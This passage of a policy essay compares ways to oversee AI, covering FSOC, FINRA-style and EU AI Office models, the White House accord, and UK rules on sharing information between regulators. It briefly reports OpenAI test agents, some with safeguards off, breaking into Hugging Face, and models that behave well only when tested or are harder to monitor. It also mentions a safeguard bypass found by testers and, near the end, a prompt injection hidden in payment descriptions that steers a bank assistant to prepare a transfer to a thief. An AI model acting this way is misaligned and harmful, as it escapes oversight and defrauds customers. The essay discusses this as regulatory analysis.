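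The emphasis changed under Yellen's successor, Scott Bessent. FSOC's 2025 annual report has a chapter on "harnessing" AI, which deals mostly with how banks, insurers and regulators can benefit from it. The chapter also identifies risks, including misuse by malicious actors, threats to cyber and national security, and financial firms' exposure to AI companies whose valuations assume strong future earnings. But FSOC treats these as things to monitor, and makes only mild recommendations. It asks members to use a new AI working group, encourage responsible adoption, and keep cooperating with industry and foreign regulators.

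According to FSOC's *Minutes of the Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025), the working group helps member agencies use AI themselves, looks for regulations that hold back responsible use by financial firms, and assesses what AI investment and adoption mean for financial stability. When Bessent presented the group at the December 2025 meeting, he warned against "a short-sighted focus on safety at all costs" and encouraged the agencies to eliminate regulations that discourage experiments with AI.

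The report's most useful recommendation for AI oversight is in its chapter on cyber risk. FSOC found that financial regulators differ in how much authority they have over the outside companies that serve the firms they supervise. It asked Congress to ensure that one of them, the Federal Housing Finance Agency, can examine such companies and enforce rules to manage the risks. A council that watches a whole system is well placed to notice such gaps and could make a similar request about AI developers, though Congress would still need to act.

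From March to May 2026, the Treasury and FSOC held four roundtables with banks, insurers, technology firms and regulators. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Concludes the Artificial Intelligence Innovation Series* (2026) lists the topics as strategy and governance, creating value, cybersecurity and risk management, and financial stability and economic security.

The discussions turned up real problems. At the April roundtable, several firms said that suppliers may add AI tools without telling them, and participants wanted agencies to make their requests for incident reports more consistent, according to the U.S. Treasury's *AI Innovation Series* (2026). In May, Jonathan Gould, the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, said that newly revised guidance on how banks should manage the risks of the models they use is not meant to apply to generative AI or AI agents, the Treasury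 reports. The guidance therefore leaves out the technology that banks are rushing to adopt. At the same meeting, participants asked regulators to start discussing who is liable when AI agents buy things.

The roundtables were consultations, though, and they leaned towards industry's requests. The Treasury said they would inform both the working group's monitoring of risks and recommendations "to address barriers to innovation". On 15 July, FSOC's members heard a briefing on the roundtables and the working group, but the Treasury's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meeting on July 15, 2026* (2026) mentions no decision about AI. The next published account, *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026), covers a meeting on 29 September and has no separate item on AI, though staff briefed members on technological innovation.

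FSOC has also proposed guidance, not finalised by July, under which it could take the milder step of voting to ask agencies in writing to address a risk. The December minutes describe this as an addition to FSOC's formal power to make recommendations, which it has "rarely used".

Other financial authorities have warned about AI more strongly. *US Treasury Report Warns AI Bubble Could Trigger Economic Shockwaves* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported in July 2026 on a Treasury draft about the damage that a repeat of the dotcom crash could do. The draft came from one department and was not a finding by FSOC. At the end of August, Andrew Bailey, who chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB), wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* (Martin, 2026) reports that he called cyber risk from the most advanced AI the "most immediate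 concern" for the global financial system. He also asked authorities to take steps to support "safe and responsible model release and deployment" (FSB, 2026).

The chair of the Financial Stability Board, an international body that cannot bind its members, has asked governments to pay attention to how developers release their models. The Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) has legal powers, and its recommendations have mostly concerned how financial firms and regulators use AI. FSOC may have had no reason to do more, since AI has not yet caused a financial crisis, but its record is poor evidence that legal powers make a council act on AI. Its leader's priorities seem to matter at least as much.

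### How far the comparison with finance holds

Detailed proposals for a national AI council modelled on FSOC seem to be rare. More often, people suggest giving existing financial bodies more to do. FedFin's *AI Financial Risk, Rules* describes a bipartisan Senate bill that would require FSOC to study AI's risks to financial stability quickly and report to Congress. FSOC and its members would then have to act on the conclusions, including through designation. FSOC's current approach doesn't require action after a finding, and the bill would fix that weakness, but only for risks to finance.

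In *From principles to practice*, Borgogno and Perrazzelli, two officials at the Bank of Italy, examine ways to coordinate the authorities responsible for finance, data protection, intellectual property, competition and telecommunications as large language models spread through these fields. They focus on joint monitoring, which would not by itself need a council that can give orders.

An article in Lawfare is more sceptical. It considers who should supervise a proposed self-regulatory organisation for AI, and objects that committees of several agencies, such as FSOC, "have proved cumbersome". The worry is fair, because the supervisor would have to approve rules, hear appeals and impose sanctions, and a committee of agency heads that meets every couple of months would do that badly. The objection applies less to watching for shared risks, which requires fewer quick decisions.

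A more basic difficulty is that financial regulators share roughly one goal, preventing a crisis, even when they disagree about how to do it. They can also express much of the danger in money: how much a bank has borrowed, how much it could lose, and how much capital it has to absorb the loss. Capital helps whatever causes the loss, so a council can ask for more of it without knowing what will go wrong.

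AI can do harm in many unrelated ways. In 2021 Tabitha Goldstaub, who chaired the British government's advisory AI Council, gave the Lords committee a list of harms ranging from discrimination and loss of privacy to damage to the climate. Regulators have no common unit for these harms, and no single safeguard works against all of them. Better data may settle a disagreement between two financial regulators about a bank, but it would not settle how much privacy to give up to protect children. A council that voted on this would be choosing between values, which is what the British government objected to in 2022.

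Even in finance, the council's goal is open to interpretation. Bessent points out in FSOC's 2025 report that the Dodd-Frank Act never defined "financial stability". He argues that stability depends on economic growth and economic security, so FSOC now also considers whether regulation imposes undue burdens. An AI council's leaders could interpret a less familiar goal like "safe AI" even more broadly, so the statute creating the council would have to name the dangers it covers.

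An AI council would also have less reach than financial councils, which work through regulators that already supervise most of the important firms. If Parliament turned the DRCF into a board, the board could direct the FCA to examine how banks use a model. It could not do the same for the developer's decisions about training and testing, because none of its members supervises them. FSOC's power of designation would not help either, because it applies only to companies that get at least 85 percent of their revenue from financial activities or hold at least 85 percent of their assets in them, and AI developers do neither.

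The comparison is closest for dangers that come from many organisations depending on the same model. Before 2008, each bank could think it sensible to buy protection from AIG, but together the banks were relying on one company that could not pay. A bank, a hospital and an insurer might likewise each choose the same good model, only for a single fault or attack to stop all three. Bailey's letter asks firms to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms", but a sector regulator can see only the disruption in its own industry.

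A council could measure this kind of risk by counting how many essential services depend on each model and testing how quickly they could switch to another. Parliament could also decide in advance what the council could order, such as a common rule for reporting failures or a requirement to keep a backup. The council would have a narrower role than the Digital Regulation Board that the Lords committee wanted. Regulators would still handle conflicts over encryption, which would go to ministers and Parliament if the regulators could not agree.

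## The view that the models need an overseer of their own

Sector regulators do not supervise how developers train and test their models, so some people want a body to oversee the models themselves.

Supporters of a separate overseer argue that regulators of AI's uses have nothing to inspect before a model is released, because no bank is using it and no customers can be misled. By the time there is something to inspect, thousands of companies may have built on the same model. Supporters also argue that many of the tests are the same for every industry, so a bank supervisor and a health regulator would gain little from separately checking whether a model can help somebody make a biological weapon.

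Outsiders already test some models before release. Stavros Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, describes how Britain's AI Security Institute received OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its launch, found a general way around the model's safeguards and published the result. METR, an independent evaluator, had access to unreleased models at four companies for a month in spring 2026. But developers grant such access at their own discretion, under non-disclosure agreements and one release at a time, as Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy note in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

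In June 2026 the US Commerce Department imposed export controls that led Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 model temporarily. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) reports that the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI, and that informal negotiations ended both restrictions. Claims Journal reports that both companies thought the government had overreacted. The episode is probably the best argument for a permanent overseer, because it suggests that a worried government will use whatever powers it has to intervene, even without a law designed for the purpose.

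The argument from timing has limits, though, because the danger can begin before release. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was still testing broke into another company's systems. An overseer would therefore have to cover models that developers use only internally. The science of testing is also unsettled. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy point out that models outgrow the standard tests, that testers do not report the uncertainty in their results, and that a certificate is weak evidence about a system that keeps changing after it is issued. A bank's regulator therefore could not treat a pass as proof that the bank's product was safe.

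Some supporters want a new public agency to oversee the models, and others want an industry-funded body under federal supervision. The EU has given the task to an office inside the European Commission.

### A new public agency

In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2026) asks Congress to create a five-member commission. It could investigate AI companies, require regular reports from them, write rules and impose fines. Companies could challenge its decisions in court. The commission could also issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats. It might have to report on the risks within 90 days of its creation, perhaps with a classified version.

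Sunstein calls his notes "preliminary, incomplete, and tentative", and he leaves open whether developers would need a licence. If they did, the commission would judge each model before release; otherwise, it would have to write rules that require testing, or wait until a threat was serious enough for an emergency order.

In *Artificial intelligence is another reason for a new digital agency* (Brookings, 2023), Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, proposes a broader agency that would oversee both AI services and digital platforms such as Google and Amazon. He accepts that existing regulators will handle particular effects in their own sectors, but argues that this does not amount to a national policy. He notes that the Federal Trade Commission's main statute dates from 1914.

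Wheeler's agency would first identify and measure a risk. Its staff would then draft a code of conduct with industry experts, and the agency would decide whether the code was good enough and penalise companies that broke it. He returned to the subject in September 2026, after a summer of safety incidents, in an article titled *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*.

A public agency would have legal power over developers, and Congress would know whom to question when something went wrong. It would also have a permanent expert staff. Sunstein's version looks easier to fit around existing regulators than Wheeler's, much of whose work would overlap with the Federal Trade Commission's.

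The usual reply is that Congress won't create such an agency soon. Wheeler made his proposal more than three years ago, and the White House opposes the idea. Gadinis reports rival proposals in the Senate, where Bernie Sanders wants to pause AI development until a new cabinet agency is in place and John Thune wants an office that could block a model's release.

Gadinis's deeper objection is that the president would control any of these bodies. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided in June 2026, the Supreme Court let the president dismiss the heads of nearly all federal agencies. Sunstein agrees that Congress probably can't make his commission independent. He suggests that a president could publicly promise to remove members only for good cause, but nobody could enforce the promise.

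This is a serious problem for an agency that could hold back a product worth billions of dollars. But it applies just as much to most existing American regulators, so it is a reason to worry about federal oversight in general, not to prefer sector regulators.

### A private regulator modelled on FINRA

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that writes rules for American brokers, inspects them and disciplines them. Brokers must belong to it and pay for it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises it. Congress has set up similar arrangements for futures trading, the reliability of the electricity grid and horse racing.

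Thomas describes in some detail how such a body would work for AI. Any developer with a model trained using at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations would have to join. He says only a handful of models on the market meet that threshold. The body's technical staff would draft safety rules, and a federal supervisor would have to approve them. Models would have to pass safety tests before anyone used them, even inside the company that made them. Separate enforcement staff would audit how developers choose training data, train their models and monitor them after release. A developer that disputed a finding could appeal to the body's board, then to the supervisor and finally to a federal court.

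The best argument for this arrangement is practical. Thomas estimates that good AI engineers cost about $1 million a year each, and says Congress does not let civil servants earn that much. Developers also know more than officials about how their models work, so they can help write rules faster. The president could not dismiss the board. Thomas concedes that Congress could in theory give a public agency the same freedom over pay and procedure, but he doesn't think it would.

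The worry is that the industry would end up regulating itself in its own interest. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare the idea to credit rating agencies, which earned their income from the companies they rated and lost the public's trust in the 2008 crisis. They would let the industry pay for shared testing equipment but not for deciding what counts as safe.

Thomas proposes that independent governors outnumber industry governors by two or three. If the body failed to write an adequate rule, the supervisor could impose its own. A levy on companies that rent out computing power would fund the body, so that no single developer could threaten to withhold funding.

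These protections are sensible, but the supervisor would need to understand the models well enough to tell a weak rule from a strong one. Thomas would build the supervisor from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing unit, and he says this would take legislation. His full plan therefore requires Congress to create a new public supervisor as well as a private regulator.

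### From the FINRA plan to a voluntary accord

Thomas first proposed a FINRA-style body in April 2026. In June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, asking developers to give the government early access to their models. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) notes that the final text cut the voluntary review from 90 days to 30. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a plan for federal oversight the same month, and Google's plan adopted the FINRA structure.

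On 14 July, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed that a standards body test developers' most capable models for dangerous cyber and biological abilities and for deception. Developers would submit the models up to thirty days before release. Taking part would be voluntary at first, but would become a condition of selling a model in the United States once the process was shown to work. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Microsoft praised the plan.

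Three days later Bloomberg reported, in an article that Claims Journal carried, that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar proposal for a new body that would report to the SEC. The plan was meant to reassure Wall Street firms worried about cyberattacks and AI companies that found the government unpredictable. It was unclear which tests the body would run, who would pay, or what the SEC would do. The choice of supervisor may not have been settled either, since Gadinis wrote in September that the body would report to a Treasury official.

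The administration also circulated a draft executive order calling for a self-regulatory organisation. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that the draft went no further.

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed a voluntary agreement with Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after the term he has told federal agencies to use for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control, which cover risks such as hacking and chemical or biological weapons. Trump called the accord morally binding. It creates no new legal requirements, though it allows that laws might eventually make sense.

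Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed Trump's voluntary safety pact with AI chief executives but called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump was still considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

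In early October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) says that it will consult consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies. On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed the first deadlines, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

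| Layer of control in the accord | First deadline |
|---|---|
| Internal controls on models during training and use | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026; meet minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team that checks whether the controls work | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent outside auditor | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent committee of the company's board | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

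The accord keeps the outside check from the FINRA proposals but drops the features that made it strong. No company has to join, each hires its own auditor, and no agency can stop a release if the audit goes badly. Stan adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House statement, under which board committees need only "aim" to meet on time.

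The deadlines make the promises easier to check. By February it should be fairly clear whether all six companies have hired an auditor, though perhaps not whether the auditors found anything.

### Two objections to a FINRA for AI

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that self-regulation tends to turn into federal control. In 1934 Congress left stock exchanges largely to govern themselves, with the SEC as a backstop. One early SEC chairman said the government would keep a shotgun behind the door and hope never to use it. By 1975 Congress had seen enough failures that it gave the SEC much more power to review exchanges' decisions, change their rules and enforce the law directly.

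Cato expects the same thing to happen to an AI body, partly because the Constitution limits how much power Congress can give private organisations. At an early stage of one case, a federal appeals court concluded that FINRA probably cannot expel a broker through a fast-track process before the SEC has reviewed the decision. Being stopped from releasing a model could matter even more to a developer than expulsion does to a broker. Loose government supervision would leave the private body holding public power without answering to the public, while close supervision would bring back the delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid.

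Cato instead proposes smaller private evaluators, each attached to an existing agency. One for cyber risks might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. CAISI would keep the agencies informed, decide which models are capable enough to need testing, and set minimum tests for all of them. Agencies would make or review any decision to punish a developer or block a release.

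Of the American proposals, Cato's makes the most use of existing regulators, and it looks quite sensible for biological risks. But it would also bring back many coordination problems. A single model could need approval from several bodies, and Cato warns that developers may look for the most lenient one. Some dangers, such as a model that behaves well only when it detects a test, do not clearly fall under any existing regulator. Cato gives CAISI the questions that need one answer for everyone, which concedes part of the case for a central overseer.

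Gadinis objects to FINRA-style plans because they would still put a federal official at the top. He would rather copy the way international accounting standards are set. The accounting profession set up a committee to write them in 1973, and for 25 years it ran like a club. The SEC then refused to recognise the committee's rules unless it changed. A board replaced it in 2001, and the members worked full-time, gave up their ties to firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. In 2009 a group of public authorities gained a veto over who joined the board, but no other power. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use the standards.

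An AI standards board of this kind would give auditors definite requirements to check, whereas the White House accord leaves those requirements mostly to the companies. Other countries might also accept it more readily than an American regulator, since Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy doubt that allied governments would accept an American body funded by the industry as the judge of international standards. But accounting standards have force because governments require companies to follow them, and the club reformed only after the SEC put pressure on it. An auditor can report that a developer broke the standard, but somebody with public authority would have to act on the report to keep the model off the market.

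### The EU's central office

The EU has already divided the work in law. Its AI Act treats a general-purpose model separately from the products that companies build with it, and gives them different supervisors:

1. National authorities supervise most products and uses. Each EU country chooses its own, and it can use existing regulators. When a bank uses AI to judge whether customers can repay a loan, for example, the supervisor is normally the national financial regulator.
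2. The European Commission supervises the developers of general-purpose models, through a unit called the AI Office. All developers have duties to document their models and to inform the companies that build on them, with some exceptions for open-source models. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.
3. The AI Board, which brings together representatives of the EU countries, helps the national authorities and the Commission apply the law consistently. It gives advice and cannot overrule either of them.

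The European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026) describes the Board's November 2026 meeting. Members discussed recent incidents and what the newest models can do, and compared how their countries were choosing authorities and dealing with banned uses of AI. They also agreed to elect a chair for two years at a time. The Irish government chaired this meeting because it held the rotating presidency of the EU Council. A scientific panel and an advisory forum also give advice.

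The Commission's powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. It can demand information from a developer, evaluate the model, and order the developer to fix a problem, restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Voluntary forums and the American stability council have no comparable powers.

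So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about their recent safety incidents. It asked how many there had been, where they affected the EU, and how each company had changed its precautions. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The companies have a legal duty to cooperate, whereas a British regulator writing to a developer outside its remit could only make a request.

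In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three policy organisations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers ask the Commission to follow up with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also point out that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and that the EU needs the capacity to verify those claims. Without that capacity, the Office's legal powers would be of little use, because it would have to rely on developers' own accounts of their test results.

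The Digital Omnibus of 2026, a set of amendments to the Act, gave the Office a larger role in supervising products too. The Commission's original proposal, from November 2025, covered two groups. The first was products built on a general-purpose model by the company that developed it, such as a developer's own chatbot. The Office already had some powers over these, and the Commission proposed making it their only supervisor under the Act, except for products, such as medical devices, that fall under certain EU safety laws. The second was AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines, which the Commission already supervises under its rules for online services.

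The reasoning for a single supervisor is sound, because a fault in a developer's own chatbot may come from the model or from the product around it, and one supervisor can examine both. But this arrangement also makes the treatment of similar products depend on who built them. The Office would supervise a developer's chatbot, while a national authority would supervise a bank's assistant that uses the same model.

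The AI Office shows that a government can supervise developers without a separate agency, though setting it up still required a new law, new powers and new staff. Putting the Office inside the Commission was quicker than starting from nothing, but the Commission also wants Europe to develop and adopt more AI. The Office works on innovation as well as enforcement, and those aims may conflict.

### What sector regulators would still need to coordinate

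A separate overseer for AI models would not settle which regulator acts when a bank's AI assistant steers customers towards poor savings accounts. Sector regulators would still need something like Britain's forum to coordinate their work.

Existing regulators would also have to work with the overseer. The regulators of banks and hospitals would need to know quickly if it found a dangerous fault in a model, and it would need to hear about failures that a hospital saw first. When either the developer or the bank could fix a fault, somebody would have to decide which of them should.

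A public agency would need legislation to settle this. Sunstein names the secretaries of defence and state and the White House budget director as examples of officials his commission might consult. None of them regulates a sector.

Secrecy would be an extra difficulty for a private body. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy expect its tests to produce findings that matter to national security, and it could not simply send those to every financial or health regulator. Cato's network of evaluators would need the most coordination, because the supervising agencies would have to agree on what to do with a model that passed the cyber tests but failed the biological ones.

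The White House accord gives existing regulators little to coordinate with, because its auditors report to a committee of the developer's board. A bank supervisor might never learn that a model had failed an audit.

The EU has the most complete answer. If a national authority investigating a high-risk product cannot get the information it needs about the underlying model, it can ask the AI Office, which has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant. But this procedure covers only one authority investigating one product. When regulators in several countries find the same fault in different products, they have to recognise that it comes from the model before they know to ask the AI Office.

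## Whether regulators can share what they know

Regulators can trace several failures to the same model only if they tell one another about the failures. In Britain, an official who shares this information without legal permission can go to prison.

Most regulators can demand documents from the companies they supervise. Ofcom has warned that companies may be fined or prosecuted if they ignore a demand or answer it falsely. In exchange, Parliament usually bans regulators by statute from disclosing what they learn about a company, with listed exceptions. Lawyers use the term "information gateway" for an exception that lets one regulator pass confidential information to another for stated purposes.

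There are good reasons for the bans. Companies are more candid when they know competitors won't see their answers, and an AI developer's documents might show a criminal how to get around its model's safeguards. But most of the lists of exceptions predate general-purpose AI, and each regulator has a different list.

### The British gateways

Part 9 of the *Enterprise Act 2002* restricts how the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can share most of what it learns about companies. The CMA may disclose this information to help with its own work, or to help another body carry out a function under one of the statutes listed in the Act. The recipient may use it only for functions of that kind. Breaking these rules is punishable by up to two years in prison.

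The CMA can also disclose information with consent, but it may need consent from two parties. If the bank in the earlier example gave the CMA its developer's test results, both the bank and the developer would have to agree before the CMA could share them on this basis.

The Act's list is based on legal function, not on who would find the information useful. HMRC's *Information disclosure Gateways with other government departments*, the tax authority's guide for its own staff, shows which bodies have listed functions. If staff are unsure about a recipient, HMRC tells them to ask what function it is carrying out and on what legal basis. The AI Security Institute would struggle to answer because it has no statute of its own.

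Ofcom shares information mainly under section 393 of the *Communications Act 2003*, which also covers what it learns under the Online Safety Act. Without a company's consent, Ofcom can generally share information about it with another regulator only if both the regulator and the function the information would serve are on a list. The CMA was already on the list when *The Communications Act 2003 (Disclosure of Information) Order 2014* added the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Both Houses of Parliament had to approve that order, and they would have to approve any other regulator a minister wanted to add.

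Section 348 of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* bans the FCA and the Bank of England from disclosing confidential information, subject to exceptions. The ban also binds anyone who receives that information from them, directly or indirectly, so a regulator that learns something confidential from the FCA can't freely tell a third regulator. The Treasury makes the exceptions through the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 (Disclosure of Confidential Information) Regulations 2001*, which largely set them out as a table of recipients and their functions.

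Lists like this have to be kept up to date. In 2012 the energy regulator was dropped from the Treasury's list by mistake, and the Treasury restored it that December through amending regulations (2012). The list covered Ofcom only for its work on postal services until further amending regulations (2014) extended its entry to all its statutory functions. Before then, the FCA could not have used that entry to warn Ofcom about a problem with broadband or television.

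Financial regulators have two other ways to spread a warning. Under the Act, the Treasury can let them give ministers information "for any purpose", which could be a way to reach the AI Security Institute, since it is part of a government department. The ban also does not cover summaries that conceal whom the information is about. Such summaries work well for a report on hundreds of banks but less well for AI, because there are so few leading developers that readers could often guess which one was being described.

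The ICO has by far the broadest gateway for receiving information. Under section 131 of the *Data Protection Act 2018*, almost no other law can stop a person from giving the ICO information it needs for its work. The main exception is for material covered by surveillance law. The ICO is less free to pass information on, because its staff commit an offence if they knowingly or recklessly disclose unpublished information about an identifiable person or business without lawful authority. That authority can come from consent, the ICO's own functions, legal proceedings or the public interest. The public interest test gives the ICO more discretion than Ofcom has, because the test doesn't depend on a list of recipients.

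Together, these laws let the four members of the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) share more with each other than one might expect from a voluntary forum with no powers, provided the recipient needs the information for its own legal functions. However, the laws do not require sharing, and they are a less reliable basis for passing warnings to regulators outside the forum, such as those for health or transport.

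### What memoranda of understanding add

A legal gateway allows an official to share information with another regulator, but the official still has to know whom to contact and what that person would want to know. Regulators use memoranda of understanding to set this out.

The FCA's *Memorandum of Understanding between the Information Commissioner and the Financial Conduct Authority* dates from February 2019. According to LexBlog, the two regulators agreed to alert each other to possible breaches of the other's rules, talk regularly and exchange information, all subject to legal restrictions on disclosure. The ICO's *Memorandum of Understanding between the Information Commissioner and Ofcom* (2026) is a similar agreement.

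With these agreements in place, an FCA supervisor who finds that the bank's assistant has shown one customer another's transactions should know to tell the ICO. But as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *ICO and FCA announce new Memorandum of Understanding* (2019) points out, both regulators could still investigate the bank in parallel.

The CMA (2015) memorandum with Ofcom on consumer protection is, by its own terms, "not legally binding", and the ICO's memorandum with HM Government (2026) also disclaims legal obligations. No memorandum can add a regulator to Ofcom's list or make an unlawful disclosure lawful.

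Some newer memoranda have a statutory basis. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 contains provisions on coordination between the CMA and other regulators, and the CMA's *Memorandum of understanding* (2024) explains how the CMA and Ofcom will implement them. The FCA and Bank of England's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2024) covers critical suppliers to the financial sector, and the law required the regulators to lay it before Parliament. If the Treasury designated an AI developer as a critical supplier, these two regulators would already have a procedure for working together. The ICO and Ofcom are not parties to this second memorandum.

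### The American council's simpler rule

The Dodd-Frank Act, which created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), lets the council request information from its member agencies and authorises them to provide it despite any other law. Congress therefore didn't need separate lists for each pair of regulators. Section 131 of Britain's Data Protection Act similarly allows disclosure despite other laws, but only to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO).

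The Office of Financial Research, a unit in the Treasury, also collects and analyses data for FSOC. It can require financial companies to provide data, by subpoena if necessary. Before issuing a subpoena, the Office must coordinate with the company's regulator, and its director must find in writing that the Office needs the data. The Office, FSOC and its members must keep the information confidential. Sharing it does not waive any legal privilege, so a bank's confidential legal advice stays protected when a regulator passes it to FSOC.

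The director of the Office, which collects the data, is a non-voting member of the council. Staff from the member agencies exchange information about recent events through the Systemic Risk Committee, which FSOC plans to keep alongside its newer working groups.

Financial agencies that already had legal permission to share information still needed an auditor to push them to do it. In 2012 the Government Accountability Office recommended that members of the Financial Stability Oversight Council share key indicators of financial risk more systematically. In 2016 it recommended that the Office of Financial Research and the Federal Reserve agree on goals for monitoring risks to the whole financial system and discuss that work regularly.

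FSOC's powers would not give it access to most information about AI models. The Office of Financial Research, which supports FSOC, can subpoena financial companies, but an AI developer isn't one. The Office could subpoena a bank for what a developer had disclosed to the bank, but it couldn't subpoena the developer for anything left out.

In Britain, Parliament could probably replace much of the patchwork of disclosure rules with one clause. The clause could let any regulator give a named body information about a serious fault in a general-purpose model, whatever other statutes say, and require that body to protect the information. The drawback is that more sensitive information would be held in one place, which would attract hackers.

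### Information that only developers have

A gateway lets a regulator share only the information it already has, and developers hold most of the useful information about their models. Different kinds of information also need different rules.

Test results are fairly easy to share once somebody has them, though a bank supervisor would need to know which version of the model the developer tested, which safeguards were on, and whether the bank uses that version. But the non-disclosure agreements that outside testers sign can block sharing that no statute forbids.

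Incident reports are useful only if regulators can match them. Suppose the same model makes an unauthorised payment at a bank and a wrong entry in a patient's record at a hospital. If neither organisation's report names the model and its version, nobody is likely to connect the two incidents. Regulators could fix this with little effort, and without new information-sharing gateways, by agreeing on a few standard questions for every AI incident report.

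Security details need the most care. Sending every regulator a description of a weakness the developer has not yet fixed would be a mistake, because attackers who obtained it could learn how to exploit the weakness. Most regulators need to know only which products are affected and what companies should do. The full description can stay with the few people who have to test the repair.

### New York's plan to share reports between states

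The first large American test of information sharing will likely involve state governments. California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws that govern the most capable AI models and cover incident reporting, according to the AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to report critical safety incidents to the state's Department of Financial Services, which otherwise regulates banks and insurers. They must report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred, according to the governor's memo in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The department opened registration for large developers in November. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General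 Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general has set up a unit to enforce the law.

California gives the equivalent job to its Office of Emergency Services, according to the National Law Review, so a developer's report may go to a financial regulator in one state and an emergency services office in another.

*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that New York send confidential reports to other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. Since a financial regulator will receive New York's reports, the state would not have to build a new system or wait for its legislature to act.

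Narayan is mainly concerned about models that developers use internally, sometimes with fewer safeguards than their public products. The main example is OpenAI's July 2026 incident, in which agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Most of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model, and OpenAI had turned off some of their safeguards for a test.

Using an existing secure platform is a sensible way to save time, but New York must also have the legal authority to send a report, and the receiving state must be able to keep it confidential. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) says that New York's public records law does not apply to the reports. That exemption would not automatically protect a copy held in another state.

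California's emergency office may also need permission to join a platform built for financial regulators. The proposal covers sharing between states, so a federal health regulator or Britain's FCA would need a separate arrangement even if every state took part.

The larger gap is in what developers have to report. Bot Mutiny explains that, under the law, a catastrophic risk involves more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. The Hugging Face break-in caused no reported injuries, so it might not have counted on that ground, although another part of the definition could apply. If no other part applied, the platform would have had no report to share about the case that motivates the proposal.

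Federal rules could also divert incident reports from the states. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) notes that all three states let developers meet some of their duties by complying with equivalent federal standards. If those standards eventually cover these reports, a state might have to ask a federal agency for information it had expected to receive directly.

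### One incident at the bank

Suppose a thief sends a bank's customers tiny payments with instructions hidden in the payment descriptions. When the bank's AI assistant reads a customer's transactions, it follows the instructions and prepares a transfer to the thief's account. Most customers notice, but a few approve the transfer. The bank finds that the trick began to work after the developer's last update.

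| Sender | Recipient | Can the report get through? |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | FCA | Yes. Banks must tell the FCA about serious problems. |
| FCA | ICO | Yes, if the ICO needs it, for example because the thief obtained personal data. |
| FCA | Ofcom | Probably not. Ofcom may have no legal function that involves a private banking assistant. |
| FCA | AI Security Institute | Probably, through a government minister. |
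| FCA | A health regulator | Only if an exception covers that regulator and its function. Otherwise the FCA could send an anonymous summary. |
| Bank | Developer | Yes, and the developer will want to fix the fault. |
| Developer | Its other customers and their regulators | Only if a contract or a specific law requires it, or the developer chooses to. |

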